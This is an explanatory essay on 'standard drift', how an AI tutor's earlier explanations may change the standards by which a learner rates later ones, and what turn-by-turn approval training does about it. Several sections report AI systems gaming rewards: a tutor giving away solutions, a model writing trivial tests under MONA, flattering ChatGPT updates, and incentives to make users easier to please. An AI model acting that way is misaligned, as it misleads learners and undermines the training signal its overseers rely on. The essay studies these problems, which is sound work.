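# Drift in a learner's judging standards across a tutoring conversation

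## A tutor scored turn by turn by the person it teaches

An AI tutor is a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) set up to teach. The learner asks questions and the tutor explains, turn by turn, for a few minutes or an hour. For some material, such tutors now do about as well as people. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 participants on questions modelled on the GRE, the American graduate-school entrance exam, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or unrelated videos. The average gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent, though the study could not establish this for the verbal questions alone. Both tutored groups gained more than the people who watched videos.

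A learner can also grade the tutor, and a developer can then train the tutor on the grades. Unlike an exam's marking scheme, which stays the same however a student prepares, the learner's opinion of an explanation may change because the tutor's earlier explanations have been teaching the learner.

The parts of such an arrangement already exist. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a programming course at Berkeley where an AI tutor sent students a message when their code failed a test. Students could immediately rate the message from 5 (helpful, everything fixed) to 1 (misleading or wrong), and they did so for about 38% of the sampled submissions. The researchers used these ratings to evaluate two tutors but not to train them. Companies do train general chatbots on such signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025)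 describes training at Meta that used the heart emojis people attach to single responses. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a plan to train teaching behaviour into the company's main models once student feedback had shown what works. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to turn-by-turn scoring, because it trained a tutor on a student's reply to each message and left the tutor unchanged where the reply showed satisfaction. But the researchers simulated the student and fixed its learning preference in advance, whereas a real learner's preference may change. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines all these parts with live learners, so much of the argument has to rest on related cases.

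### The set-up and its vocabulary

A student might be learning conditional probability, which is how likely one thing is once you know that another has happened. She has read that a person who tests positive for a rare disease can still be unlikely to have it, even when the test is good, and she asks the tutor why.

The tutor can give her a vivid analogy. A smoke alarm that never misses a fire also goes off when someone burns toast, and because people burn toast far more often than they start kitchen fires, most alarms are false. Or the tutor can derive the answer by splitting everyone who tests positive into the sick and the healthy, then dividing the number of sick positives by the total number of positives. Healthy people are so numerous that even a small error rate among them adds many false positives to the denominator. The analogy is quick and she will probably remember it, but the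 derivation, though more work, gives her a method she can use on other problems. She reads whichever explanation she gets, presses "approve" or "disapprove", and asks her next question, perhaps about what a second positive test would add.

When the student presses the button, she gives a *turn-level approval*, a rating of a single explanation made when she receives it. Her rating depends on her *judging standard*: the criteria she applies, the weight she gives each one, and how good an explanation must be for her to approve it. Students have different standards. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), about a fifth of the 1,157 students who had criticisms or suggestions wanted clearer and deeper explanations, a category that included requests for both depth and concise answers. *Standard drift* is a change in the student's standard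 during the conversation. It is separate from any gain in her knowledge or improvement in the explanations.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts. The tutor's *policy* is its rule for what to write next, given the conversation so far. In a language model, this rule is a set of probabilities over possible continuations, which depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *reward* is the score for one message, here one point for approval and none for disapproval. The *return* of a message is its own reward plus the rewards on later turns, each multiplied by the *discount factor*, a number from zero to one, once for every turn of delay. Suppose the student disapproves of the first explanation and approves of the next two. The first explanation's return is 2 if the discount factor is 1, 0.75 if it is 0.5, and 0 if it is 0. *UserRL* (2025), a framework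 for training agents that converse with users, includes an option of this kind called "reward-to-go".

A *policy-gradient update* uses these returns to change the model's weights. After the model's explanation gets a score, the training program works out which small change to the weights would have made that explanation more probable, and makes the change in proportion to the score. Usually it first subtracts an average from the score, so that explanations with below-average scores become less probable. Over many conversations, this shifts the tutor towards whatever tended to come before a good score. The method is older than today's tutors. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes dialogue systems that learned this way from numerical ratings, which users gave either after each turn or after the whole dialogue.

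That last choice matters a lot here. In *turn-myopic training*, each explanation gets credit only for the approval on its own turn (a discount factor of zero), while in *full-conversation training* it also gets credit for approvals on later turns.

### Why not reward the end result?

Teachers care about how the learner ends up, which is a good reason to reward a tutor for the learner's final state. But training can only reward a measurement of that state, and a tutor can produce a state that scores well and has little other value.

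Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor model on maths problems with a simulated student. They rewarded each conversation according to how often the student could give the right answer afterwards. With only this reward, the tutor raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points and gave the solution away in 89.5% of conversations. Before this training, the same model had raised success by 11.3 points and given the solution away in 29.3% of conversations. The simulated student answered with the whole conversation in front of it, so copying scored as well as understanding. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever AI judges rejected the teaching. Depending on the size of the penalty, the tutor gave the solution away in between 5% and 25% of conversations and raised success by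 between 21 and 31 points.

Hiding a test from the tutor helps protect it against this. For this reason, Northcutt and colleagues never showed their AI tutors the final test and told them in the prompt not to speculate about it. Satisfaction is harder to protect, because it depends on the learner's own standards, which the tutor can influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to the plan, and she would really be satisfied at the end.

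In their toy model, Bob hates being shown conspiracy theories and scores the first one at minus 100. Seeing it makes him a believer, so he scores each later one at plus 100. Over three or more steps, a system therefore gets the highest total score by converting him.

What happened to Alice could also happen to the probability student. Full-conversation training credits an opening analogy with the student's approval of it and a share of every approval after it. If a run of analogies teaches her to be content with feeling that she has understood, she will approve later turns more easily, and training will credit the analogies for those approvals.

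Scoring each explanation separately also shows which messages deserve credit. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave a whole conversation one score and spread it equally over the tutor's messages, so a muddled hint in a good conversation got as much credit as the hint that helped. Scores for each turn don't have to come from the learner's approval. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored every candidate message half on the predicted chance that the student's next reply would be correct and half on a teaching rubric, again without real students. But approval comes from the person being taught, and it also works for explanations that don't end with a question.

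A drawback of turn-myopic training is that it counts only the student's immediate reaction. The student may dislike the derivation today but follow everything more easily next week because of it, and full-conversation training would give the derivation credit for some of that improvement.

### What scoring each turn seems to fix

Turn-myopic training is meant to remove any reason for the tutor to prepare the learner for later turns. The best-known experiment testing this idea involves no teaching. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model solve programming problems in two steps. First it wrote tests for the problem and got a score for whether the tests were correct. Then it wrote a program and got a score for how many of its own tests the program passed, so the first step affected how hard it was to score well in the second.

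Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. A typical one gave the program an empty list and expected zero, so a program that always returned zero would pass. The measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers then credited each step only with its own score, without changing the scores, so the model no longer gained from writing an easy test at the first step. The measured reward was lower, but the programs were better.

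Suppose the student approves of the smoke-alarm analogy on turn one, and the analogy also makes her easier to please on turn five. Under turn-by-turn scoring, her approval on turn five trains only the explanation given on that turn. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, explained to the podcast host Daniel Filan that future rewards no longer pass back to the current action.

Filan asked why the model didn't write trivial tests anyway, since they are still correct and even a short-sighted model should find them as good as any others. Lindner answered that the AI rater probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, and that otherwise only the model's initial leanings would have decided which tests it wrote. This seems right, but it is less reassuring for tutoring than for programming. Turn-myopic training removes an incentive to soften the student's standard without adding one to make it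 stricter. The AI rater could at least see that a test was flimsy, whereas a student who has just enjoyed an analogy can hardly mark it down for how it will affect her judgment four turns later.

Scoring each turn separately also doesn't stop a tutor from winning approval in a bad way on a single turn. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. Han and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded a chatbot for hearts. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them in live tests and became noticeably bubblier, and too much of this training produced sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!" In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,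 newly added as a reward, as a likely contributor. All of this can happen within one turn, even if the user's standards never change.

### Two questions that come apart

A learner's standard may drift during tutoring, and turn-myopic training may select for drift by favouring tutors that cause it. The first is a claim about people and the second is about a training method. They are easily confused, but showing that one is true leaves the other open.

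A student's standards can drift even if nobody trains the tutor on her ratings and no reward favors behavior that causes the drift. For example, a developer might write an instruction to open with an everyday comparison. (Study mode ran on written instructions of this general sort at its launch.) After six comparisons, the student might expect another and disapprove of a derivation that she would have approved at the start.

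Learners do seem to change over a course of AI tutoring. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports on an eight-week trial of Google's Gemini tutor in which questions aimed at building skill rose from 68% to 90% of students' queries, while requests for solutions fell from 25% to 10%. Teachers led those lessons, so the change cannot be attributed entirely to the tutor, and the figures describe what students asked for, not how they judged the answers. The trial therefore gives little more than a reason to take the possibility of drift seriously.

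*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would increase the reward the system receives in training. An incentive in this sense doesn't imply that the system wants to behave that way, or even that it will learn to.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. Some readers are harder to predict than others, and the recommender would score better if they left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. But if its learning method never connects today's recommendations with which readers visit tomorrow, it will not learn to act on that incentive.

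The tutor under turn-myopic training looks much the same. A more easily pleased student would give more approvals in total, but the update after each explanation does not depend on that total. Krueger and colleagues add that such an incentive can return without any change to the reward if another process that is sensitive to the later effects starts choosing between versions of the system.

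## What a judging standard is and how it can change

A student's judging standard consists of her criteria, their weights, and the pass mark that an explanation has to reach. Any of these can change during a conversation.

Suppose the probability student wants an explanation to be easy to follow and to leave her understanding why a positive test for a rare disease proves so little. By "understanding" she means that she could solve a similar problem herself. She scores each explanation from 0 to 10 on these two criteria, weights ease at 0.4 and understanding at 0.6, and approves if the weighted total is at least 6. The smoke-alarm analogy gets 9 for ease but only 3 for understanding, for a total of 5.4, so she disapproves. The derivation gets 4 for ease and 9 for understanding, for a total of 7, so she approves.

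A few turns later, she might approve of the same analogy for any of three reasons. She may have lowered her pass mark to 5. She may have kept the pass mark but given ease more weight, 0.7 against 0.3 for understanding. Or she may now use "understanding" to mean something else, perhaps that the answer no longer feels surprising. In that sense, she gives the analogy 8 for understanding and the derivation 6.

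| Her standard | Analogy's total | Derivation's total | What she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.4 | 7.0 | The derivation |
| Lower pass mark | 5.4 | 7.0 | Both |
| New weights | 7.2 | 5.5 | The analogy |
| New meaning of "understanding" | 8.4 | 5.2 | The analogy |

A student who becomes more lenient approves of more explanations but ranks them in the same order. If she changes how she weights her criteria or what she means by one of them, the ranking can reverse, so that she now rejects the derivation. An observer couldn't tell from her approvals alone which of these had changed, but could tell from separate scores for each criterion. She still gives the analogy 3 for understanding if only the weights have changed, but 8 if the meaning has.

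A weighted total is a usable approximation of how students judge, although they don't actually do these sums and some criteria don't work by addition (one false statement might ruin an otherwise excellent explanation). In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers score research ideas on eight qualities and overall, on two occasions. They estimated each quality's weight from how strongly it predicted the overall score, which let them test for changes in the weights separately from a general rise or fall in the scores.

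A student may also start without much of a standard. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who work with language models grade a model's outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. The researchers call this "criteria drift". Someone new to conditional probability may likewise have no settled idea of what understanding it would involve until she has read an explanation or two. This still counts as standard drift, because she judges later explanations by a standard she didn't have when she read the first.

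### Older names for these changes

Researchers met the same problem long before AI tutors existed, when they compared people's answers to a questionnaire before and after some event. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied attempts to improve organisations, distinguished three kinds of change. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) quotes their definitions. In *alpha change*, the thing people are rating changes, while their scale and their idea of the thing stay constant. In *beta change*, people have recalibrated part of the scale. In *gamma change*, they have redefined what they are rating.

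Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, give examples of beta and gamma change. Beta change has occurred if someone gives a piece of behaviour a rating of 2 and later gives identical behaviour a 3. Gamma change has occurred if "peer leadership" means something different to managers after a training course. They add that the organisation may have wanted this second change, so that all its managers would rate their staff with the same idea in mind.

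For the probability student, alpha change would mean that the tutor's explanations had really improved. Lowering the pass mark is a form of beta change, and changing what "understanding" means is gamma change. The 1976 scheme has no separate category for changes in how much weight the student gives each criterion.

Howard and colleagues came to the problem independently in 1979, through a puzzle in education research. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) recounts how people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, although they said in interviews that it had helped. Howard's team suggested that the participants had changed their internal standard for what counts as dogmatic, and called this *response shift*. The same thing can happen in ordinary courses. According to *Back to the future* (2020), an article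 on evaluating programmes, participants sometimes rate their understanding lower at the end than at the beginning even though it has improved, because they have revised their idea of what there was to understand.

Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, pointed out that even a properly randomised experiment can give invalid results if the treatment changes the standard by which people rate themselves, because the treated and untreated groups are then using different scales. For example, if a developer assigned students at random to two tutors and one tutor got more approvals, that tutor might have given better explanations or made its students easier to please.

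Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, brought the idea into medicine, where seriously ill patients often report a surprisingly good quality of life. They named three parts of response shift, which correspond closely to the three changes in the table. *Recalibration* is a change in a person's internal scale. Vanier and colleagues imagine someone who rates back pain at 5, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable, then has an agonizing kidney stone and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. *Reprioritization* is a change in how much each part of life counts, such as when friendships come to matter more than physical ability after a disabling car crash. *Reconceptualization* is a change in what the concept being rated means to the person, such as when someone who has been through depression starts to count exhaustion as part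 of mental health.

These patients rated their own lives, whereas the student rates something a tutor wrote. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, extend the concept to any subjective evaluation that relies on personal criteria, including judgments of other people and of works of art. Rating an explanation seems to fit this description. But most of the evidence behind the theory comes from patients who had weeks or years to adjust to an illness, so it gives little idea of how far a standard could move in an hour of tutoring.

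Researchers also disagree about what "response shift" refers to. Sprangers and Schwartz used the term for the change in the person, while Vanier and colleagues use it for the effect on the scores, when they change in a way that the thing being measured does not fully explain. Standard drift is a change in the person, so it can happen without affecting the ratings. For example, if the student's pass mark falls from 6 to 5 while the tutor sends her only derivations worth 7, she approves all of them both before and after the change.

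### When approval rises and the standard stays the same

Ratings can also change in a way that looks like drift when the standard has not changed. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, imagine patients who rate their most acute pain lower than before, although their pain in general has hardly changed. They may have got used to pain, which would be response shift, or they may have taken a painkiller that works only on acute pain.

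Suppose the student rates explanations from 1 to 5 instead of pressing a button, and gives a 3 on turn two and a 5 on turn nine. If this is drift, both explanations might be equally good analogies, and she might like the later one better because the six turns in between taught her to expect only an analogy. But other causes could have produced the same ratings.

The tutor's explanations may simply have improved. By turn nine, the tutor has learned from the learner's questions that she confuses the chance of testing positive if you are ill with the chance of being ill if you test positive, and now explains the difference. To check this, a researcher could show both explanations, unlabelled and in random order, to students who have the same confusion but haven't talked to the tutor. If they also rate the later one about two points higher, the improvement could explain her ratings without any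 change in her standard.

The learner may also rate a later explanation higher because she knows more. Suppose both explanations are equally terse and use the notation P(A | B), the probability of A given B, which she couldn't read on turn two but can read on turn nine. Her standard hasn't changed, since she wanted an explanation whose steps she could follow on both turns. To test this, a researcher can ask for ratings from students who learned the notation from a textbook and never saw the tutor's other explanations. If they also give the later explanation a 5, her new knowledge is enough to explain her rating.

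Trust is harder to separate from the standard. If the tutor finds a mistake in the learner's homework on turn five, she may start assuming that its derivations are correct instead of checking them. She still wants a correct explanation but needs less evidence that she has one. If she gives only a 3 to an equally good explanation from a source she doesn't know, trust probably explains the 5 she gave the tutor's. Trust turns into drift if she stops caring whether she could check a derivation at all, because one of her criteria has then lost its weight.

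After fifty minutes she may also be tired and press 5 to get to the next question. Vanier and colleagues class answers that don't depend on the question's content as response bias, which they distinguish from response shift. A tired student would probably give even a plainly bad explanation a 5, but so might a student whose pass mark had fallen a long way. Asking her to rate explanations of the same quality after a break is a better test, because if she still gives them 5s once rested, she is more likely to have changed her standard.

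Finally, the difference may be noise. People who rate the same thing twice often give two different answers. Zhang and colleagues calculated from repeated ratings that one person's score had to move by about 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 before they could be confident that the change was real. If students rate explanations about as noisily, a rise from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale would only just be large enough. Averaging over many ratings or many students helps, because noise goes in both directions and tends to cancel out, while a shared drift does not. But if half the students become stricter and half more lenient, the average may not move at all.

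### Anchor explanations

A student can rate the same explanation early in the conversation and again later. If her rating of this *anchor explanation* rises from 3 to 5, the tutor's improvement can't be the reason, because the wording hasn't changed. Medical researchers similarly ask patients to rate a written description of an imaginary state of health at several points in time. Zhang and colleagues gave each researcher one human-written idea on both occasions, mixed in with AI-generated ideas. They then subtracted any change in the human-written idea's score from the later scores of the AI's ideas, to find out whether the AI's ideas had really improved.

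Several anchors of different quality are more informative than one. Suppose the student first rates three of them 2, 3 and 4. If she later rates them 3, 4 and 5, she has moved her whole scale up by a point. If her later ratings are 1, 3 and 5, she has stretched the scale and is now harsher on weak explanations and more generous to good ones.

Bedeian and colleagues describe such changes with a straight line:

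later rating = *a* + *b* × earlier rating

When the whole scale moves up by a point, *a* is 1 and *b* is 1. In the stretched case, *a* is −3 and *b* is 2. They used people's ratings of an ideal workplace instead of anchors, reasoning that actual conditions can improve between two questionnaires but an ideal can't. A researcher can then use the line to convert the earlier ratings of actual conditions to the later scale and look for real change.

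A student may rate an unchanged anchor differently because she has learned more, even if her standard is the same. Suppose the anchor is a terse derivation in unfamiliar notation. At first she gives it 2 for ease and 6 for understanding, a weighted total of 4.4, and disapproves. After learning the notation, she gives it 6 and 9, a weighted total of 7.8, and approves. Her weights, her pass mark and what she means by "understanding" haven't changed, so her standard has not drifted, and it would be a mistake to subtract the anchor's rise from her other ratings. New knowledge can also lower an anchor's rating, for example if she now notices a missing step. If new knowledge raises the rating while a stricter standard lowers it, the anchor may get the same score twice even though both her knowledge and her standard have changed.

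This is probably a worse problem for explanations than for health. A description of someone who can't climb the stairs means the same thing whatever the reader has since learned, but how well an explanation works for a student depends on what she already knows. An anchor about something she had mastered before the conversation would reduce the problem, although she might not judge easy material by the standard she uses for new material. She might also remember her first rating and repeat it.

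### Then-tests

Howard and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the *then-test*. After the programme, people rate themselves as they are now, then immediately rate themselves as they were at the start. This is meant to make the two ratings comparable, because people should use their present standard for both.

Suppose the student rates her understanding of conditional probability at 3 out of 5 both before and after the conversation. Afterwards, she also rates how well she understood it at the start, and gives that a 1. By the then-test's logic, her understanding rose by two points (from 1 to 3 by her present standard), and her standard became stricter by two points (she now gives a 1 to what she once gave a 3). Her original before and after ratings are the same because these two changes cancel out.

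A learner can answer the same question about an explanation. An anchor rating measures how good the explanation is for her now, and a then-test measures how good it was for her when she first read it. If new knowledge alone raised the anchor rating from 3 to 5, she should still say the explanation deserved a 3 at the time, since she couldn't read the notation. If she has become more lenient, she should say it deserved more than a 3 even then. Together, the two methods could in principle distinguish new knowledge from drift, provided that she remembers what reading the explanation was like and judges that memory by her present standard.

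In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered questions before and after radiotherapy, and found that neither condition held. The patients changed what they were comparing themselves with more often between the present rating and the then-test, minutes apart, than between the ratings before and after treatment (83 times against 70). One woman rated her present quality of life 3 by comparing it with her life before cancer, then rated her life at the first interview 7 by comparing it with the present. Patients' memory was also unreliable. They thought of the same period as they had the first time, and described it in a similar way, in only 60 of 162 answers.

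People may also infer what they were like instead of remembering it. A student who has just spent an hour with a tutor expects to have learned something, so she may give her earlier self a low rating. *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest* (2005), a study of a family programme, suggests that ratings made in hindsight can be more biased than ordinary ones, especially when some answers are more socially desirable than others. Sprangers and colleagues point out that testing people's memory of their first rating doesn't solve this, because someone with a new standard may be unable to recall an answer she gave by the old one. Researchers still use the then-test because they have nothing better. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee-surgery patients, counts a shift as meaningful only if it covers at least a tenth of the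 scale, to allow for faulty memory.

Different methods can also give different results for the same people. Schmitt and colleagues had 110 students rate their instructor early in a course and again around the time of the first exam. A method based on then-tests and one based on the statistical pattern of the ordinary ratings led to fairly similar conclusions about how the students' judgments had changed, but a method that used ratings of an ideal course led to rather different ones.

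Sprangers and colleagues conclude that no existing numerical method can establish by itself that a rating's meaning has changed, and they recommend asking people to explain their answers. For the student, this could mean asking what she meant by "understanding" when she rated the anchor the second time. Her answer would help, though she may not have a good one. Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026), in *Response shifting*, reviewed 14 studies that looked for response shift in what patients said. In some, patients struggled to describe how their idea of a good life had changed, and researchers often found it hard to tell a new definition from new priorities.

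## Evidence that earlier explanations change later judgments

Nobody seems to have tried anchor explanations or then-tests on students during AI tutoring. The nearest evidence comes from classrooms, training courses, and experiments on how people judge AI output. Much of it shows that people judge differently after seeing examples, but less of it shows that their standards have changed. The studies closest to ordinary teaching also lasted much longer than a conversation.

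### Classrooms

In *Sociomathematical Norms, Argumentation, and Autonomy in Mathematics*, Yackel and Cobb (1996) followed a class of American second-graders, aged about seven, for a school year to learn how a teacher and pupils settle what counts as an acceptable explanation, or as a solution that really differs from the last one. They filmed every mathematics lesson and interviewed each child at the beginning, middle and end of the year. The class started without a list of criteria, and the teacher, who was new to this way of teaching, worked them out along with the children. Yackel and Cobb call the understandings a class reaches *sociomathematical norms*.

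Early in the year, some children judged an answer by who had given it. One child tried to settle a disagreement in group work by discussing who had the best pencil, and then who was smartest. Another time, a girl, Donna, correctly said that a picture had six more green chips than red. When the teacher asked the class whether that was right, she changed her answer to seven and then to eight. Later she protested that she had said six and he had told her no, although he had only repeated the question. He asked whether she would change her name if he kept asking for it. He said she should have stuck to six and offered to prove it.

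Two months into the year, the children were rejecting each other's explanations. A girl named Travonda added 12 and 13 by stacking the numbers and adding the digits in each column. Her answer was right and the teacher repeated her steps, but several children objected. One of them, Jameel, went up to the screen to show that each 1 stood for a ten, so the total was 20 and 5 more. By near the end of the year, Jameel had begun to judge whether an explanation would work for other people. When two girls were moving small cubes around on a projector, he asked how anyone sitting further away could tell that a solid-looking strip was made of ten cubes, although he could probably follow the explanation himself.

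The teacher never said that one solution was better than another, but the children could tell from his reactions. When he showed them four red chips and six green ones, several children found the total by counting one at a time. Travonda suggested moving a chip across to make five and five, and he told the class that he liked that. The next solutions were all new to the class, and they all rearranged the chips instead of counting them one by one. He hadn't explained what was good about Travonda's solution, so the children had to infer it from his delight. An AI tutor that greets the probability student's first everyday comparison with "What a great way to see it!" could likewise be teaching her what counts as understanding.

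This evidence about standards is detailed but inconclusive. Yackel and Cobb studied one class without a comparison class, and they say they chose episodes that illustrate the idea well. They inferred the norms from patterns in the discussions and never asked a child to judge the same explanation twice. The children were also learning arithmetic all year, so Jameel may have had the same standard in September and only later become able to see when an explanation fell short of it. A child can also go along with what her class accepts without adopting it as her own standard. Still, the move from pencils to place value is hard to explain by better arithmetic alone.

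Yackel and Cobb also argue that every classroom establishes norms about acceptable explanations, whatever the teaching style. If that is right, a tutor can't avoid influencing those norms. But in this class, other children often raised the objections, so a student who works alone with an AI tutor, as most do, may hear none.

Second-graders have few settled ideas about mathematical explanation, so they may be easier to influence than older students, who have had years to form theirs. *Transforming sociomathematical norms in a South African grade 11 classroom* reports on 23 learners studying analytical geometry. The researchers found that the teacher had to start from the learners' existing norms, then disrupt them, and only then build new ones with the class. This suggests that an older learner's standards may take deliberate work to change. But the teacher was also the article's first author,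 so the person trying to change the norms also helped decide whether they had changed.

### Training courses

Adults can change their standards too, at least when a course sets out to teach them a new one. The people in Howard's example had apparently learned a stricter idea of dogmatism. But such a course deals directly with the quality that people then rate in themselves, while a lesson on probability isn't about how to judge explanations. Estimates of the shift also tend to come from then-tests, which rely on people's memory. The 110 students in Schmitt and colleagues' study are closer to the tutoring case because they were rating their instructor, but the conclusion about what had changed depended on the method.

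*Beyond Scores* (2026) gives a more recent example, in which trainee teachers used an AI tool that diagnosed pupils' difficulties. The tool explained each diagnosis by breaking it down into criteria, such as whether the pupil lacked some earlier piece of knowledge. One trainee had assumed that a pupil hadn't revised, until she read in an explanation that the question itself might be at fault. The researchers tentatively suggest that the trainees' whole way of diagnosing may have shifted more than it would have through practice alone. If they are right, people can pick up criteria from an AI's explanations and use them in their own judgments. However, the trainees were judging pupils' work, not the explanations.

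A more controlled demonstration comes from research on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers tried to get people to choose between sequences of actions on a particular basis, either by training them or by changing the interface. People's choices shifted in the intended direction even though the reward that defined how good the sequences were stayed the same.

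This rules out one of the usual alternatives, since the things people were judging had not improved. It leaves open whether they had adopted a new standard or were doing what they thought the researchers wanted. A tutor could have either effect on the probability student by telling her that a good explanation gives her a picture in her head. She would approve of more analogies in both cases, but probably only a new standard would last after she switched from the tutor to a textbook.

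### People who grade AI output

Shankar and colleagues' study of criteria drift is a better guide to what might happen by accident, because nobody in it was trying to change anyone's standards. The nine participants had up to 40 minutes each, about as long as a tutoring session. A language model had picked out well-known people, companies and other names from 100 tweets and written a sentence about each. The participants thought aloud while they graded some of the outputs as good or bad and wrote criteria for checking the rest automatically.

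Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria after meeting a kind of mistake they hadn't foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had a rule that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how often outputs had exceptions, they wanted the rule to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. They seem to have lowered their demands to fit what the model usually produced. The probability student might do the same if her tutor's derivations regularly skipped a step.

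Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. This is stronger evidence of drift than a new criterion, because the output had not changed, although they may have noticed something they missed the first time. Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. So a person's ratings can stay steady while her standard changes, because she doesn't like to contradict herself.

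The study was small, and its participants had answered a public call for people interested in how to check AI evaluators, so they may have thought harder about their criteria than most people. The researchers also did not have participants grade the same output blind at the beginning and the end. The participants could have been discovering what they had wanted all along, as one suggested by saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

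Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, repeated the exercise with material much closer to tutoring. Half of their 20 participants worked on nutrition and half on algebra teaching. The algebra group was five school mathematics teachers and five people who had once had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. They read a request to an AI tutor, such as a request for a hint on a half-solved equation, and wrote criteria for a good response. Then they read three responses from different language models and added to or revised their criteria. They did this for three requests, spending about 25 minutes on each.

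The responses influenced the criteria people wrote. Before reading any, the mathematics teachers had no criteria about visual formatting, but afterwards they added or revised an average of 1.8. The average number of criteria about encouragement rose from 0.8 to 1.4. One teacher had just read a response that affirmed what the student had got right, and decided that responses should do this. People also reacted to flaws in the responses. A former tutoring student wrote that the tutor should guide students to the answer rather than showing them their error straight away.

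Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this was criteria drift, since their participants may only have been describing the particular responses in front of them. They compare this to *overfitting*, where a machine-learning model learns the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones. The question is a good one, partly because five language models given the same task also produced criteria that matched features of the responses they had just received. Reading a response can suggest new criteria to a judge even if she hasn't changed her mind.

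A researcher could tell the two apart by checking whether the new criteria carry over to the next request. A teacher who has come to care about formatting should mention it when she reads that request, before she sees any responses. A teacher who was only describing the last batch of responses has no particular reason to mention it. Szymanski and colleagues' participants wrote fresh criteria for their second and third requests after reading responses to earlier ones, so the researchers could in principle have looked for carry-over. But they varied the order of the requests to even out such effects rather than to measure them.

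People may also rewrite a criterion because an AI judge has misapplied it. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners developed criteria for an AI judge over six tasks and ran 131 evaluations. They made their criteria more specific to the task, switched to a different AI judge, or changed their own judgments. Only changing their own judgments looks much like drift in standards, and even then a participant may have decided that the AI judge's result pointed to a real mistake. *EvalAssist* recommends showing people a variety of tasks so that their criteria don't become too specific, which fits the worry about overfitting.

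### The same research idea, weeks apart

Zhang and colleagues had each of 63 researchers at Duke University rate one human-written idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. The idea came from a recent paper in the researcher's own field, and nobody told the participants that they would see it again. On each occasion they also rated six AI-generated ideas. The study collected 7,938 ratings in all.

On average, they rated that idea 0.44 points higher out of 10 the second time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, and a change at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight if people had become no more lenient or strict overall. The average rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points depending on how the researchers handled extreme ratings, and only some of these results were statistically significant. This is only weak evidence of drift in one direction,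 although the paper's title says that scientific judgment drifts.

There is stronger evidence that individual ratings are unstable. Ratings of overall quality had a reliability of about 0.59, where 1 would mean that everybody gave the same rating twice. On a similar measure, agreement between the two occasions was 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity, the quality that matters most to a tutor. If the probability student is as inconsistent about clarity, a single approval is weak evidence of her standard.

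Zhang and colleagues estimated the weights that researchers gave to the eight qualities and found no significant change between the two occasions. This counts against assuming that a student who sees several analogies in a row will soon give ease more weight than understanding.

It doesn't rule that out, however. The analysis estimated average weights for the whole group, so opposite changes in different people could have cancelled out. The participants also worked in research. A third were faculty members, and the rest were postdoctoral fellows, graduate students or research staff. The study did not set out to teach them anything between the two occasions. A beginner in probability has much less practice at judging explanations, and an hour with a tutor is meant to change how she thinks about the subject.

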